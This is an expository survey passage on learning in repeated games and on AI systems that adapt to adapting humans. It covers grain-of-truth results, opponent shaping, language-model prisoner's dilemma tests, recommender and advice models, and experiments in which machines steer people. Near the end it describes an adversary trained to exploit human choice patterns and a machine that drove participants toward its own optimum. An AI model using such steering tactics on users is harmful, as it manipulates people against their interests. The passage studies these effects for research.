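The set of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can follow solves the grain-of-truth problem. It contains every computable strategy, as well as Bayes-optimal strategies for a wide range of priors over the set, because a player can ask the oracle which of its actions has the higher expected value. If two actions are tied, the oracle's random answer decides between them. Two Bayesian players can therefore randomise in matching pennies without either preferring to.

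Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the set because the set violates its requirement about deterministic strategies. One strategy in the set queries the oracle in round t for what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so this strategy differs from each of them in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either. The set is countable, so payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

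Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct the set of strategies explicitly and prove that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over it converge to approximate equilibrium play in any computable repeated game.

A program can approximate some reflective oracles increasingly well, but it can never determine how close its approximation is. The players must also all use the same oracle, which settles in advance how they resolve ties and circular questions. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to see how it could be justified for people in general. They speculate that it may be more reasonable for people who share a culture.

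### When the players don't know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs. Players that also have to learn the game can get stuck, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian players play matching pennies without knowing it. Player 1 shows heads, heads, tails in a repeating cycle, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, although it could win all of them by always showing heads. Player 2 could also win every round, by showing the opposite of player 1's cycle. Neither ever changes, because each started with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever.

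Thompson sampling avoids this problem because its random draws make the players explore enough. In any computable game, if all players use it over the set of environments defined with the oracle, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1. But as with asymptotic optimality, a player that has already fallen into a trap meets this standard.

### Predicting oneself

The Bayesian players described so far treat their own actions as free choices that carry no information about the partner. Meulemans and colleagues study players that also predict their own actions, treating themselves as part of the environment. Such a player can learn that its partner resembles it, perhaps because both are copies of the same AI model. Its own inclination to cooperate is then evidence that its partner will cooperate too.

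Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above is played only once, and the agent believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability ρ. The agent expects a payoff of 0.6ρ if it cooperates and 0.2ρ + (1 − ρ) if it defects, so cooperation has the higher expected payoff when ρ is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent certain that it faces an exact copy of itself expects 0.6 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting.

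Reasoning of this kind follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcomes to expect given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, counts only an action's effects. It recommends defection here because the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's simultaneous choice. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential view is right for agents that are part of the world they predict. They also prove that a prior favouring simple worlds makes such agents expect others to be somewhat similar to themselves, since a world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

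If these players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each player's strategy is then nearly best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the players are. Those beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if the player chose differently, and the players approach an equilibrium based on their true similarity only under further conditions. Meulemans and colleagues propose constructing beliefs with this grain of truth using an idealised predictor that can reason about worlds whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

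### Why an equilibrium can be a bad outcome

Players at an equilibrium may still be doing badly, like the two Bayesians who started at 50% and defect forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two Thompson samplers that converge to equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma won't necessarily cooperate, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Whether they cooperate depends on their priors and on chance.

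By the folk theorem, any achievable combination of average payoffs is an equilibrium outcome if it gives every player more than its minimax payoff and the players are patient enough. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. In this prisoner's dilemma, it is 0.2. To sustain such an outcome, the players agree on a pattern of moves, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff from then on.

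Permanent mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this kind if the discount factor is at least 0.5, because a single defection gains 0.4 and the punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 0.4 in every later round. But a very unequal pattern can also be stable. If the agent always cooperates while its partner defects in three of every five rounds, the agent averages 0.24 per round and the partner 0.84. With a discount factor of 0.95 or more, the agent does better to accept this than to defect and receive 0.2 in every later round.

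The theorem relies on there always being a future in which to punish. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Liu and colleagues note that whenever the one-round game has a single equilibrium, the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated game is to play it in every round. (An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies remain best responses after every possible history, so that no player relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.)

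### Which equilibria RP-Regret leads to

RP-Regret takes the opponents' reactions into account, so Liu and colleagues study what happens if every player keeps it low. They consider players who all have sublinear RP-Regret over T₀ rounds and then repeat that sequence of strategies forever. If the strategies have limited memory and always give each action some minimum probability, the result is an approximate subgame perfect equilibrium. This equilibrium is weaker than the usual kind because it only rules out gains from alternative strategies that change slowly over time.

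Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes a correlated version of such an equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate their random choices. Its error bound shrinks as T₀^(−2/7), where T₀ is the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes about 11 times as many iterations.

Neither result shows whether the players will reach a good equilibrium. Liu and colleagues leave this to future work, but in the stag hunt simulations described earlier, minimising Local RP-Regret led to the better outcome more often, which suggests that it can help. Players get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. In a single round, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other player is more than two thirds likely to hunt stag too. In a repeated game, hunting stag in one round can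 also make the other player more willing to do so in later rounds.

The players in the simulations remembered the last one, two or three rounds and adjusted their strategies over 100,000 steps. Both used the same method, so the results don't show how well it works with a different kind of partner.

### Opponent shaping

In opponent shaping, an agent tries to get a better outcome by influencing how its partner learns. In a well-known version that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent assumes that its partner adjusts its strategy by gradient steps, which are small changes in the direction that most increases the partner's payoff. The agent then includes the effect of its behaviour on the partner's next step when it calculates its own gradient.

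For a small example, let x be the agent's effort on a joint project and y its partner's. The agent earns y − x², so it benefits from the partner's effort and pays for its own. The partner earns −(y − x)², so it wants to match the agent. After each round, the partner takes a gradient step of size 1/4:

new y = y + ¼ · 2(x − y) = ½y + ½x.

If an agent treats its partner's effort y as fixed, its own effort x only lowers its payoff, so it reduces x to 0. The partner's effort then falls to 0 too, and the agent earns nothing. A shaping agent takes into account that raising x raises the partner's next effort by half as much, so it maximises ½y + ½x − x² and chooses x = 1/4. The partner's effort then also approaches 1/4, and the agent earns 3/16 per round. If it looked many updates ahead, it would maximise x − x², choose x = 1/2 and earn 1/4 per round.

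The agent doesn't always need a formula for the partner's updates. In model-free opponent shaping (Lu et al., 2022), the agent treats the partner's whole learning process as one long episode and learns by trial and error over many such episodes.

Most of these methods have no guarantees. Liu and colleagues mention one that provably converges, but only if the opponents take simple gradient steps like the partner above. Meulemans and colleagues object that shaping methods often assume the other agents aren't shaping in return. If both players shape each other, each predicts the other using an update rule that the other isn't following. To correct this, an agent has to model how the other player models the agent's own shaping, which is circular in the same way as the grain-of-truth problem.

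### Language models in repeated games

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how language models respond to different partners in repeated games. They say most earlier studies reported average scores or win rates, which can hide important differences. For example, a model that cooperates with everyone may earn the same score as one that cooperates only with reliable partners. Jung and colleagues tested five small open models: three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and two ordinary instruction-tuned models.

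In the main experiment, the models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with computer opponents whose chance of cooperating depended on the previous round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator 0. Some opponents were generous and always cooperated after the model had cooperated. Others were extortionate, cooperating only sometimes after cooperation and never after a defection.

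The reasoning model Qwen3-8B often calculated the payoffs for a single round and defected. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. In one game, the model estimated p at 0.5 from past moves and defected because that would earn 3 points on average instead of 1.5.

This calculation treats p as fixed, but p depends on how the model plays. Against the more forgiving of the two generous opponents, p is 1 if the model always cooperates but falls to about 0.31 in the long run if it always defects. Always cooperating therefore earns 3 points per round, while always defecting earns only about 2.2.

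Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder that the best move for a single round may not lead to the highest total score. They measured its effect by how much more often a model cooperated with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. For Qwen3-8B, this difference rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because the model kept cooperating with generous opponents. The reminder hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model that cooperated slightly more with extortionate opponents than with generous ones. Jung and colleagues conclude that some reasoning models fail to cooperate because they consider too short a horizon, not because they lack the ability. They tested the reminder on only these two models, so larger ones may react differently.

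A larger difference between the two cooperation rates doesn't always mean higher earnings. Qwen3-8B soon stopped cooperating with extortionate opponents, with or without the reminder. But against the harsher of them, always cooperating earns about 1.9 points per round in the long run, while always defecting earns only 1. Refusing to be exploited makes sense if it can change the opponent's behaviour, but these opponents followed fixed rules.

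Jung and colleagues also had the models play each other, in groups of five copies of the same model. Each pair played ten rounds anonymously. In some groups, two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. Their presence raised the cooperation rate of the other three by about 9 percentage points among reasoning models, but lowered it by about 10 points among instruction-tuned ones. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated more in these groups and started defecting later.

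## Mathematical models of people who adapt to an AI system

A person who uses an AI system for months may become more skilled, grow tired of some content or stop taking advice. The guarantees in the earlier sections may not cover such a person, because each assumes something about how the environment responds. Theorists have therefore modelled one kind of change at a time. Each model has a state that summarises the person and a rule for how that state changes, and most come with a theorem about how well a system can do.

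### Options that improve with use

Suppose an agent chooses between two options 1,000 times. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 0.01 the first time, 0.02 the second time and so on, until it reaches 1 at the hundredth use and stays there. B might be an exercise that a patient finds hard at first. A short-sighted agent that tries both once and then repeats whichever gave more will choose A from then on, for a total reward of 499.51. Always choosing B would have given 950.5.

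External regret barely reflects this mistake. After a single trial, B would have yielded only 0.02 in any later round, so the agent's external regret is 0.49, the reward it lost in that trial. Its policy regret is about 451. But the short-sighted choice is wrong only over a long horizon. In a game of fewer than 99 rounds, always choosing A earns more than always choosing B.

Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021), in *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, use this kind of model for decisions about loans, funds for communities within a city, and recommendations. Option i gives a reward of fᵢ(m) the m-th time the agent chooses it, and doesn't change while the agent chooses other options. The reward rises at first, in steps that never get larger. It may later start to fall, and after that it never rises again. For example, a bank first lends to the most creditworthy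 applicants from a community, and their repayments raise the community's average credit score. Later loans go to people who are more likely to default, which lowers the average.

Their algorithm, Single-Peaked Optimism (SPO), tries every option about log T times. From then on, it always chooses the option with the highest optimistic forecast for the remaining rounds:

- If the option's payoff did not fall at its last use, SPO assumes that it will keep rising by the same amount each time, up to the maximum of 1.
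- If the payoff fell, SPO assumes that it will stay at its current level.

In the example, SPO tries each option seven times. It then forecasts that the remaining 986 rounds would yield a total of 943 from B or 493 from A, so it stays with B and earns 947 overall. If B had stopped improving at 0.3, the forecast for B would have dropped below the forecast for A after 31 uses of B, and SPO would have lost about 10.5 points by trying B.

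Lindner and colleagues prove that SPO has sublinear policy regret for any fixed set of such curves if it observes payoffs without noise. Each curve stays between 0 and 1 and eventually moves in only one direction, so it approaches a long-run level. In a long enough game, always choosing the option with the highest long-run level is nearly optimal. SPO stops choosing the other options after a share of the rounds that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, because a curve with an upper limit cannot keep rising by noticeable amounts.

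When payoffs are noisy, SPO uses the most optimistic curve that fits the data, but Lindner and colleagues give no regret bound for this version. They tested it on a simulated user who finds new content engaging at first and gradually loses interest, until engagement reflects only how much the user values the content. SPO did better than six other algorithms over long horizons and worse than some of them over short ones.

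### Why the guarantee comes without a rate

SPO's guarantee applies when the curves stay the same as T grows. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2022) instead let the curves depend on T. In *Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward*, they prove that for any algorithm and any T, some set of rising curves causes policy regret proportional to T, even if the algorithm is given T in advance.

A version of their construction with two options and 1,000 rounds shows why. Both options give a reward of n/1,000 on their n-th use for the first 500 uses. After that, one stays at 0.5 while the other keeps rising to 1. Always choosing the better option earns 500.5. An agent that picks the worse one finds this out only after 500 uses, when it's too late to start again with the other, so it does best to stay, earning about 375 in total. An agent that picks at random therefore loses about 63 on average. In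 a game ten times as long, with curves that rise a tenth as fast, it loses ten times as much.

With k options, the best policy can earn k/2 times as much as any given deterministic algorithm. For ten options, that factor is 5, but it is at least 50 for an algorithm that gives every option equal turns. Patil and colleagues' algorithm keeps choosing an option until it stops improving. Its worst-case factor grows in proportion to k, which is the best possible rate for deterministic algorithms. Given enough time, it also allows every option to reach its full potential. Patil and colleagues emphasise this because the options may be people who start out disadvantaged.

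*Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) gives a lower bound of order √k and explains why the curves need a restricted shape. If rewards could rise in any pattern, one option might give a reward of 0 for its first T/2 uses and 1 for each use after that, while all the others always gave 0. An agent would have to spend half the game on the right option before it could tell that option from the others.

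In Ryabko and Hutter's terms, each fixed set of curves gives a value-stable environment. An agent that knows the curves in the first example loses at most 49.5 points by starting B late, however long it has spent on A. But no upper limit on this loss holds for all possible curves, so no single rate of learning can hold for all of them.

### Tastes that shift with the menu

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models a recommender system that chooses a menu of k out of n items in each round, from which the user picks one. The user's state is a memory vector v, which lists each item's share of the user's past choices. A preference model, unknown to the system, turns v into a score for every item, and the user picks each item on the menu with a probability proportional to its score. The system earns a reward for the chosen item, and each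 item's reward may change arbitrarily from round to round. The system must also keep the user's overall consumption diverse.

Suppose there are ten videos and each menu contains two. Video X has a score of 0.1 + 0.9v, where v is its share of the user's past choices, and every other video has a score of 0.4. A user who has never watched X picks it 20% of the time when it is on the menu. If the system puts X on every menu, the user comes to like it more, and its share eventually settles at about 62%.

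Agarwal and Brown compare the system only with item distributions that it could produce immediately, whatever the user's memory. They call this set EIRD, for "everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions". In the example, no distribution in EIRD gives X more than 20%, because a user who has never watched X won't pick it more often than that. The benchmark therefore leaves out anything the system could gain by cultivating a taste first. Open-ended regret is similarly lenient.

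Their algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, relative to the sufficiently diverse distributions in EIRD, so reducing the bound on average regret to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The algorithm first offers menus that keep the user's past choices spread almost evenly, and learns the preference model from what the user picks. It then uses this model to calculate which mix of menus will produce which choices. The algorithm requires every item to have some minimum score, and it needs a preference model that can be extrapolated from a small region of memory vectors, such as a polynomial of limited degree.

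Two negative results explain why Agarwal and Brown chose such a modest benchmark and such a restricted class of models. The first is that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best fixed mix of menus, even when given the exact preference model. In their counterexample, a system can earn a mix's late rewards only by committing to that mix early, and it can't undo the commitment.

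The other result concerns preference models that cannot be extrapolated. After t rounds, one more choice changes the memory vector by only about 1/t, so moving it a given distance takes longer and longer. Suppose the system has to observe the user at 51 different memory vectors, and moving between any two of them requires raising some item's share by at least 0.5. This takes at least 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million, rounds, even if the system can dictate every choice. Learning about a partner who uses fictitious play is slow for the same reason.

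### When the user forgets

Real users probably care more about what they watched last week than what they watched years ago. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) therefore multiplies the weight of every past choice by γ in each round, which gives the user an effective memory of about 1/(1 − γ) rounds.

If the length of this memory grows with T, the system no longer needs a preference model it can extrapolate. Scores only need to vary smoothly with the memory vector, because the vector changes slowly enough for the system to keep its estimates up to date. If the user's liking for an item also rises roughly in proportion to its familiarity, and the memory's length grows more slowly than T, the system can compete with almost every distribution of items instead of only those in EIRD.

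Even with a short memory of constant length and rewards that never change, arbitrary smooth preferences can make regret relative to EIRD grow faster than any fixed power of the number of items. Agarwal and Brown prove that finding the most rewarding distribution that the system can sustain is NP-hard in general, even given a complete description of the user's preferences. In the video example, the system can sustain a 62% share for X because a user with that history keeps picking X 62% of the time.

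### Advice that people follow only sometimes

An assistant that gives advice has even less control than a recommender, since the user can ignore the advice. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows with a small example that this can make good advice harmful. The user first chooses left or right. Left gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. Right leads to a second choice, where right gives 1 and left gives −1. Without help, the user goes left at the first choice, but would choose at random if faced with the second.

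The best plan is to go right twice. If the assistant recommends this, and the user follows each piece of advice with probability α, the expected reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α².

With the advice, the expected reward exceeds 0.5 only if α is above 1/2. At α = 0.25, the advice reduces the expected reward to about 0.44, because it sometimes leads the user to the second choice but then fails to get them through it.

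Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this problem for any MDP. They assume that the person follows the advice with probability θ, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

effective policy = θ · (advised policy) + (1 − θ) · (usual policy).

For any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which advice that assumes full compliance is worse than no advice, by an arbitrarily large margin. But if neither the advised policy nor the person's usual one is optimal, a person who follows the advice only part of the time may do better than one who always follows either policy.

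If the assistant knows θ and the person's usual policy, it can solve both problems by treating the person as part of the environment. The probability of each next state is then θ times its probability under the advised action, plus 1 − θ times its probability under the usual one, and the rewards combine in the same way. The result is an ordinary MDP, which standard methods solve efficiently. Dieckow and Murena note that advice based on this MDP never leaves the person worse off than they would be alone. In the example, the assistant would recommend left whenever α is below 1/2.

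### Learning how much advice a person takes

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models the probability that a person follows advice as depending on the situation and on the advice itself. The assistant knows the task and the person's usual policy, but not these probabilities. The algorithm starts by assuming that the person will follow all advice, and lowers its estimates when the person doesn't. Starting from an overestimate works because greater compliance never lowers the best result the assistant can achieve. When an optimistic estimate makes a piece of advice look worth giving, the assistant gives it and soon finds out whether the estimate is right.

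For a task with S situations, A actions and H steps, the number of episodes in which the advice is more than ε worse than the best possible is of order H²S²A/ε². With 20 situations, four actions, ten steps and an ε of 1 point out of 10, this is 160,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and a single person will rarely provide that much data.

Chen and colleagues also allow the assistant to stay silent. If each piece of advice carries a penalty of β, the optimal assistant gives advice only when it can improve the person's expected total by at least β compared with saying nothing for the rest of the episode. Their algorithm for this version works without advance knowledge of the task or the person's usual policy, but its bound grows with H⁵ instead of H².

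Dieckow and Murena's assistant samples possible users from its current beliefs about the user and recommends what would be best for them. When the user took at most 30% of the advice in a simulated navigation task, it did about as well as an assistant that knew the user's true parameters. The most damaging error was overestimating how often the user would comply.

All these guarantees assume that the person never changes, so one piece of advice doesn't affect how likely they are to take the next. Suppose the user in the example follows the first piece of advice with probability 0.8 but the second with probability 0.4. An assistant that expects 0.8 both times predicts a reward of 0.74 from recommending right twice, but the true average is 0.42, so it would have done better to say nothing. Dieckow and Murena ran one test in which the user's willingness to accept advice decayed exponentially.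 Their assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical moments, but their theorem doesn't cover this case.

### A strategy that each encounter changes

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, model people who change both how they act and how they react. In their main example, a self-driving car repeatedly meets the same human driver. The car can see the traffic situation s. It cannot see the driver's current strategy z, which may be defensive or aggressive, or the rule ϕ by which the driver revises that strategy. If a_R is the robot's action and a_H the human's, each step works as follows:

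- a_H = π_H(s, z)
- new z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, ϕ)
- new ϕ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, ϕ)

Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods for influencing people are special cases that leave out the last line. These methods can predict that a driver will slow down when the car merges in front, but not that the driver will eventually stop slowing down. In Sagheb and colleagues' driving experiments, people learned to ignore or avoid a car that used one of these methods.

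Their simulated driver becomes more assertive if the car has merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters. Suppose merging earns the car 3 if the driver yields and 0 otherwise, while staying behind earns 1. Suppose also that the driver yields only when it is not assertive. A car that expects the driver always to yield merges every time, so it earns 3 in each of the first four encounters and nothing after that. A car that knows the rule can merge four times, stay behind three times and repeat this cycle, earning an average of 15/7, or about 2.1, per encounter.

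When the rule is unknown, the car maintains probabilities for the possible values of z and ϕ and updates them after every action it observes. The best policy given these probabilities also accounts for what the car can learn by testing the driver. Computing that policy exactly is rarely feasible, so Sagheb and colleagues use approximate planners. In simulations of 100 encounters, their car had fewer collisions and kept the driver slower, as it was rewarded for doing, than a car that treated every encounter as a separate game.

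They give no regret bound, and their framework is too general to have one without further assumptions. It can represent the unforgiving partner from the running example with a ϕ that changes once and never changes back. Even an exact solution is optimal only on average under the car's initial beliefs, so the car could still enter a trap that those beliefs make unlikely.

### Inferring the goals of someone who is still learning

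A system meant to help a person also has to find out what the person wants. The usual methods infer this from behaviour and assume that the behaviour is already close to optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, a film viewer explores several genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers. The system sees the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoys them.

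Suppose the viewer is a no-regret learner whose total regret over T choices is at most f(T). The system can identify the best option by always guessing that it was the viewer's last choice. It makes the same mistakes as the viewer one step later, plus possibly one at the start, so its total shortfall is at most 1 + f(T). If the best option depends on the situation, the system remembers the viewer's last choice in each situation, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

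The system can't learn much more than this from a no-regret learner. If the viewer chooses thrillers every time, the reward might be 1 for thrillers and 0 for comedies, or 1/2 for both, and the viewer has no regret in either case. Whatever the system estimates, the distance between the true and estimated pair of rewards is at least 0.35 per round in one of these cases, so the total error grows linearly with T. This matters as soon as the viewer runs out of thrillers, because the system can't tell whether a comedy would be a good substitute.

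A person who makes mistakes reveals more, because how often they pick each option depends on how much better they think one is than the other. In the Boltzmann model, the viewer picks option a with probability proportional to exp(β · R̂(a)), where R̂(a) is the viewer's current estimate of its reward and β measures how consistently the viewer picks the option with the higher estimate. If β is 2 and the viewer picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the estimated reward of thrillers is higher by ln(0.73/0.27)/2, or about 0.5.

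Abdel Sadek and colleagues' system applies this formula to the frequencies of all choices so far. The early choices reflect the viewer's inexperience, but they count for less in the average as more choices are added. If the viewer's total error is of order √T, so is the system's, apart from a logarithmic factor. The system needs the value of β, and the bound becomes very weak if the viewer almost never picks some option. It is an open question whether similar guarantees hold for two other measures of error in the Boltzmann model.

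The viewer's choices in this model don't depend on what the system does. If the system acted on its guesses and soon recommended only thrillers, the viewer might never try the genre they would like most, and the theorems would no longer apply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what a system could gain by influencing the person's choices as well as observing them.

### Which general assumptions the models satisfy

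The table compares the models with the assumptions behind the general results in earlier sections.

| Model | Bounded memory | Recoverable | Known learning rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Returns that rise and may fall** | No | Yes | No, only the shape of the curves | Sublinear policy regret for fixed curves, but no common rate |
| **Shifting tastes, full memory** | No | Not always | No, only a class of preference models | Regret of order T^(3/4) against EIRD |
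| **Shifting tastes, fading memory** | Approximately | Yes, if the memory length is fixed and scores vary smoothly | No, but γ is known | Sublinear regret for long memories, weaker results for short ones |
| **Partial adherence** | Yes, the person forgets past advice | Only if the task is | The person doesn't learn | Near-optimal advice after enough episodes |
| **Hidden strategy** | Depends on ϕ | Depends on ϕ | No, only beliefs about ϕ | No regret bound |
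| **Person who is still learning** | Not applicable | Not applicable | In part | The best option, and reward values only in the Boltzmann model |

The last row has no entry for memory or recovery because the system's actions don't affect the person. In the row for partial adherence, past interactions don't affect how the person responds, but each response may have lasting effects on the task. For example, a patient who ignores one crucial recommendation may suffer permanent harm, even if they follow the next one.

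Mini-batching requires an environment whose response depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds, so it suits the simulated driver but not the models with rising returns or full memory. In the two-option example, with batches of ten rounds, B looks worse than A until the agent has used B about 50 times. EXP3 may rarely choose B that often in a short game, and the number of uses required is higher if B improves more slowly.

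To steer a learner, an optimiser needs to know both the learning rule and the learner's payoffs, and none of the models gives the system both. The model of a person who is still learning comes closest. However, if the system knows only that the person has no regret, it can infer from their choices which option is best, but not what the others are worth. Zhang and colleagues found a similar obstacle for optimisers in repeated games.

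## What experiments show about people and adapting machines

The models in the last section assume a rule for how people respond to a machine. Researchers have tested such assumptions by having people interact with machines that adjust to them, usually in short online or laboratory tasks. There is much less evidence about what happens over months of ordinary use.

### A game in which both sides adjust

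Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, recruited three groups of 20 people online, one for each version of a continuous game. Participants moved a cursor left or right, which set a number h between −1 and 1, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which depended on h and on a second number m. A machine chose m, and participants never saw it. The machine had a cost of its own to minimise:

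- person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- machine's cost = h² + ½m² − hm

The person does best at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine at h = m = 0. Game theory singles out several other points, depending on what each side knows about the other. The formulas give these costs:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
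| **Person leads (Stackelberg)** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| **Consistent conjectures** | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| **Machine's optimum** | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m by gradient descent, moving it in whatever direction lowered the machine's cost at the current h. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, at seven different adjustment speeds. At the lowest speed, the machine held m at −0.2, and the best a person could do was h = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. At the highest speed, the machine matched the cursor at once, so m always equalled h. People could then move the machine by moving the cursor, and the best point they could reach was 0.2.

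As the machine's speed increased, the median actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg point. At the lowest speed they differed significantly only from the Stackelberg point, and at the highest speed only from the Nash equilibrium. The machine was in the position of the learner from the section on steering, and its fast reactions helped the person. According to the formulas, the person's cost is 44% lower at the Stackelberg point than at the Nash equilibrium, while the machine's is the same at both.

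### How the machine gained the upper hand

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how strongly the person reacted to its actions. It used policies of the form m = Lh, starting with L = 1. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs, and in the second trial of each pair the machine added a small constant to m. The estimate was the change in h divided by the change in m. The machine then switched to the L that would be best if this reaction stayed the same, and repeated the procedure ten times.

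But people's reaction changed with every new L. In theory, L rises to about 1.35 and settles at a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side correctly estimates how the other reacts and does its best given that estimate. Each step is correct given the machine's latest estimate, but the machine's cost more than doubles along the way. In the experiment, play moved toward this equilibrium, and the person did better while the machine did worse. The shift from the first to the last iteration was statistically significant for the policies but not for the actions. The machine made the same kind of mistake as the carmaker in the first section, who assumed that other drivers would keep reacting as before.

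In the third experiment, the machine compared whole policies instead. It used one value of L for a trial and a slightly different value for the next, measured its own cost in both, and moved L in the direction of the lower cost. It needed no model of the person, because its measured cost already included the effect of the person's response.

This procedure should lead to L = 5/11. If a person at h = 0 moves slightly to the right, the move directly raises their cost at a rate of 2/15. It also pulls m to the right, which lowers their cost at a rate of 22/75 per unit that m moves. When the machine moves 5/11 as far as the person, the two effects cancel, so the person has no reason to leave the point that is best for the machine.

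After ten iterations, people's actions had moved significantly away from the Stackelberg point and towards the machine's optimum. The machine's final cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible, although L still differed significantly from 5/11. Both can be true because the machine's cost is nearly flat around its optimum. At L = 0.55, for example, the machine's cost would be only about 0.0008. The person's cost is 20% higher at the machine's optimum than at the Stackelberg point, even though people responded about as well as they could to every policy they faced.

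Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment with a different starting policy and with nine targets for the machine, and play again moved to the machine's optimum. All nine were within 0.1 of the centre in both h and m, so the tests don't show how far a machine could push people. Results from all three experiments also held up with cost functions of a different shape. However, each group had only 20 people, so a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real.

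The machine's success in the third experiment depended on conditions much like those for mini-batching. People had to settle on a response within a 20-second trial, and that response could not depend much on what they had learned in earlier trials. Both conditions are plausible for someone watching a bar for less than 15 minutes. A person who understood the procedure could have defeated it by responding badly whenever L went down, which would have made the machine's measurements misleading. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of such reasoning. Participants received $2 whatever their cost and could not see what the machine was doing.

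### Steering people with a model of their choices

A machine can also learn its strategy before it interacts with anyone. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from people who had played a task under normal conditions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against this simulated person, and tested it on new participants.

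In the choice task, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw whether their pick earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary determined which squares would give a reward. It tried to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. Always picking the same square would therefore have earned 25 rewards, whichever square it was. The 157 participants nevertheless chose the target 70% of the time.

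Simulations show how the adversary did this. It assigned rewards to the target when the person was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to notice them. Once the person had settled on the target, it rewarded that choice only some of the time, saving rewards for later. If the person switched to the other square, it briefly assigned more rewards to the target. If the person tended to alternate, it placed a reward on the other square just after the person had tried it and was about to switch back.

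How well these tactics worked depended on how the learner updates. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, got it to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the simulated people to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learning to choose the target 55% of the time. This agrees with the theory of steering, in which an optimiser needs to know something about the learning rule it faces. The results also suggest that the relevant memory of a person in such a task is small. Dezfouli and colleagues considered only networks with three to ten memory cells, so everything a participant had learned so far had to be summarised in at most ten numbers.

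The second task tested whether people could hold back a response. They saw 350 symbols and had to press a key for the common type, which made up 90%, but not for the rare type. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about what the participant did. The 139 people who faced its order made 11.7 errors on average, a modest increase over the 9.5 made when the order was random. The adversary had moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more prone to mistakes, while still spreading them out enough to catch people off guard.

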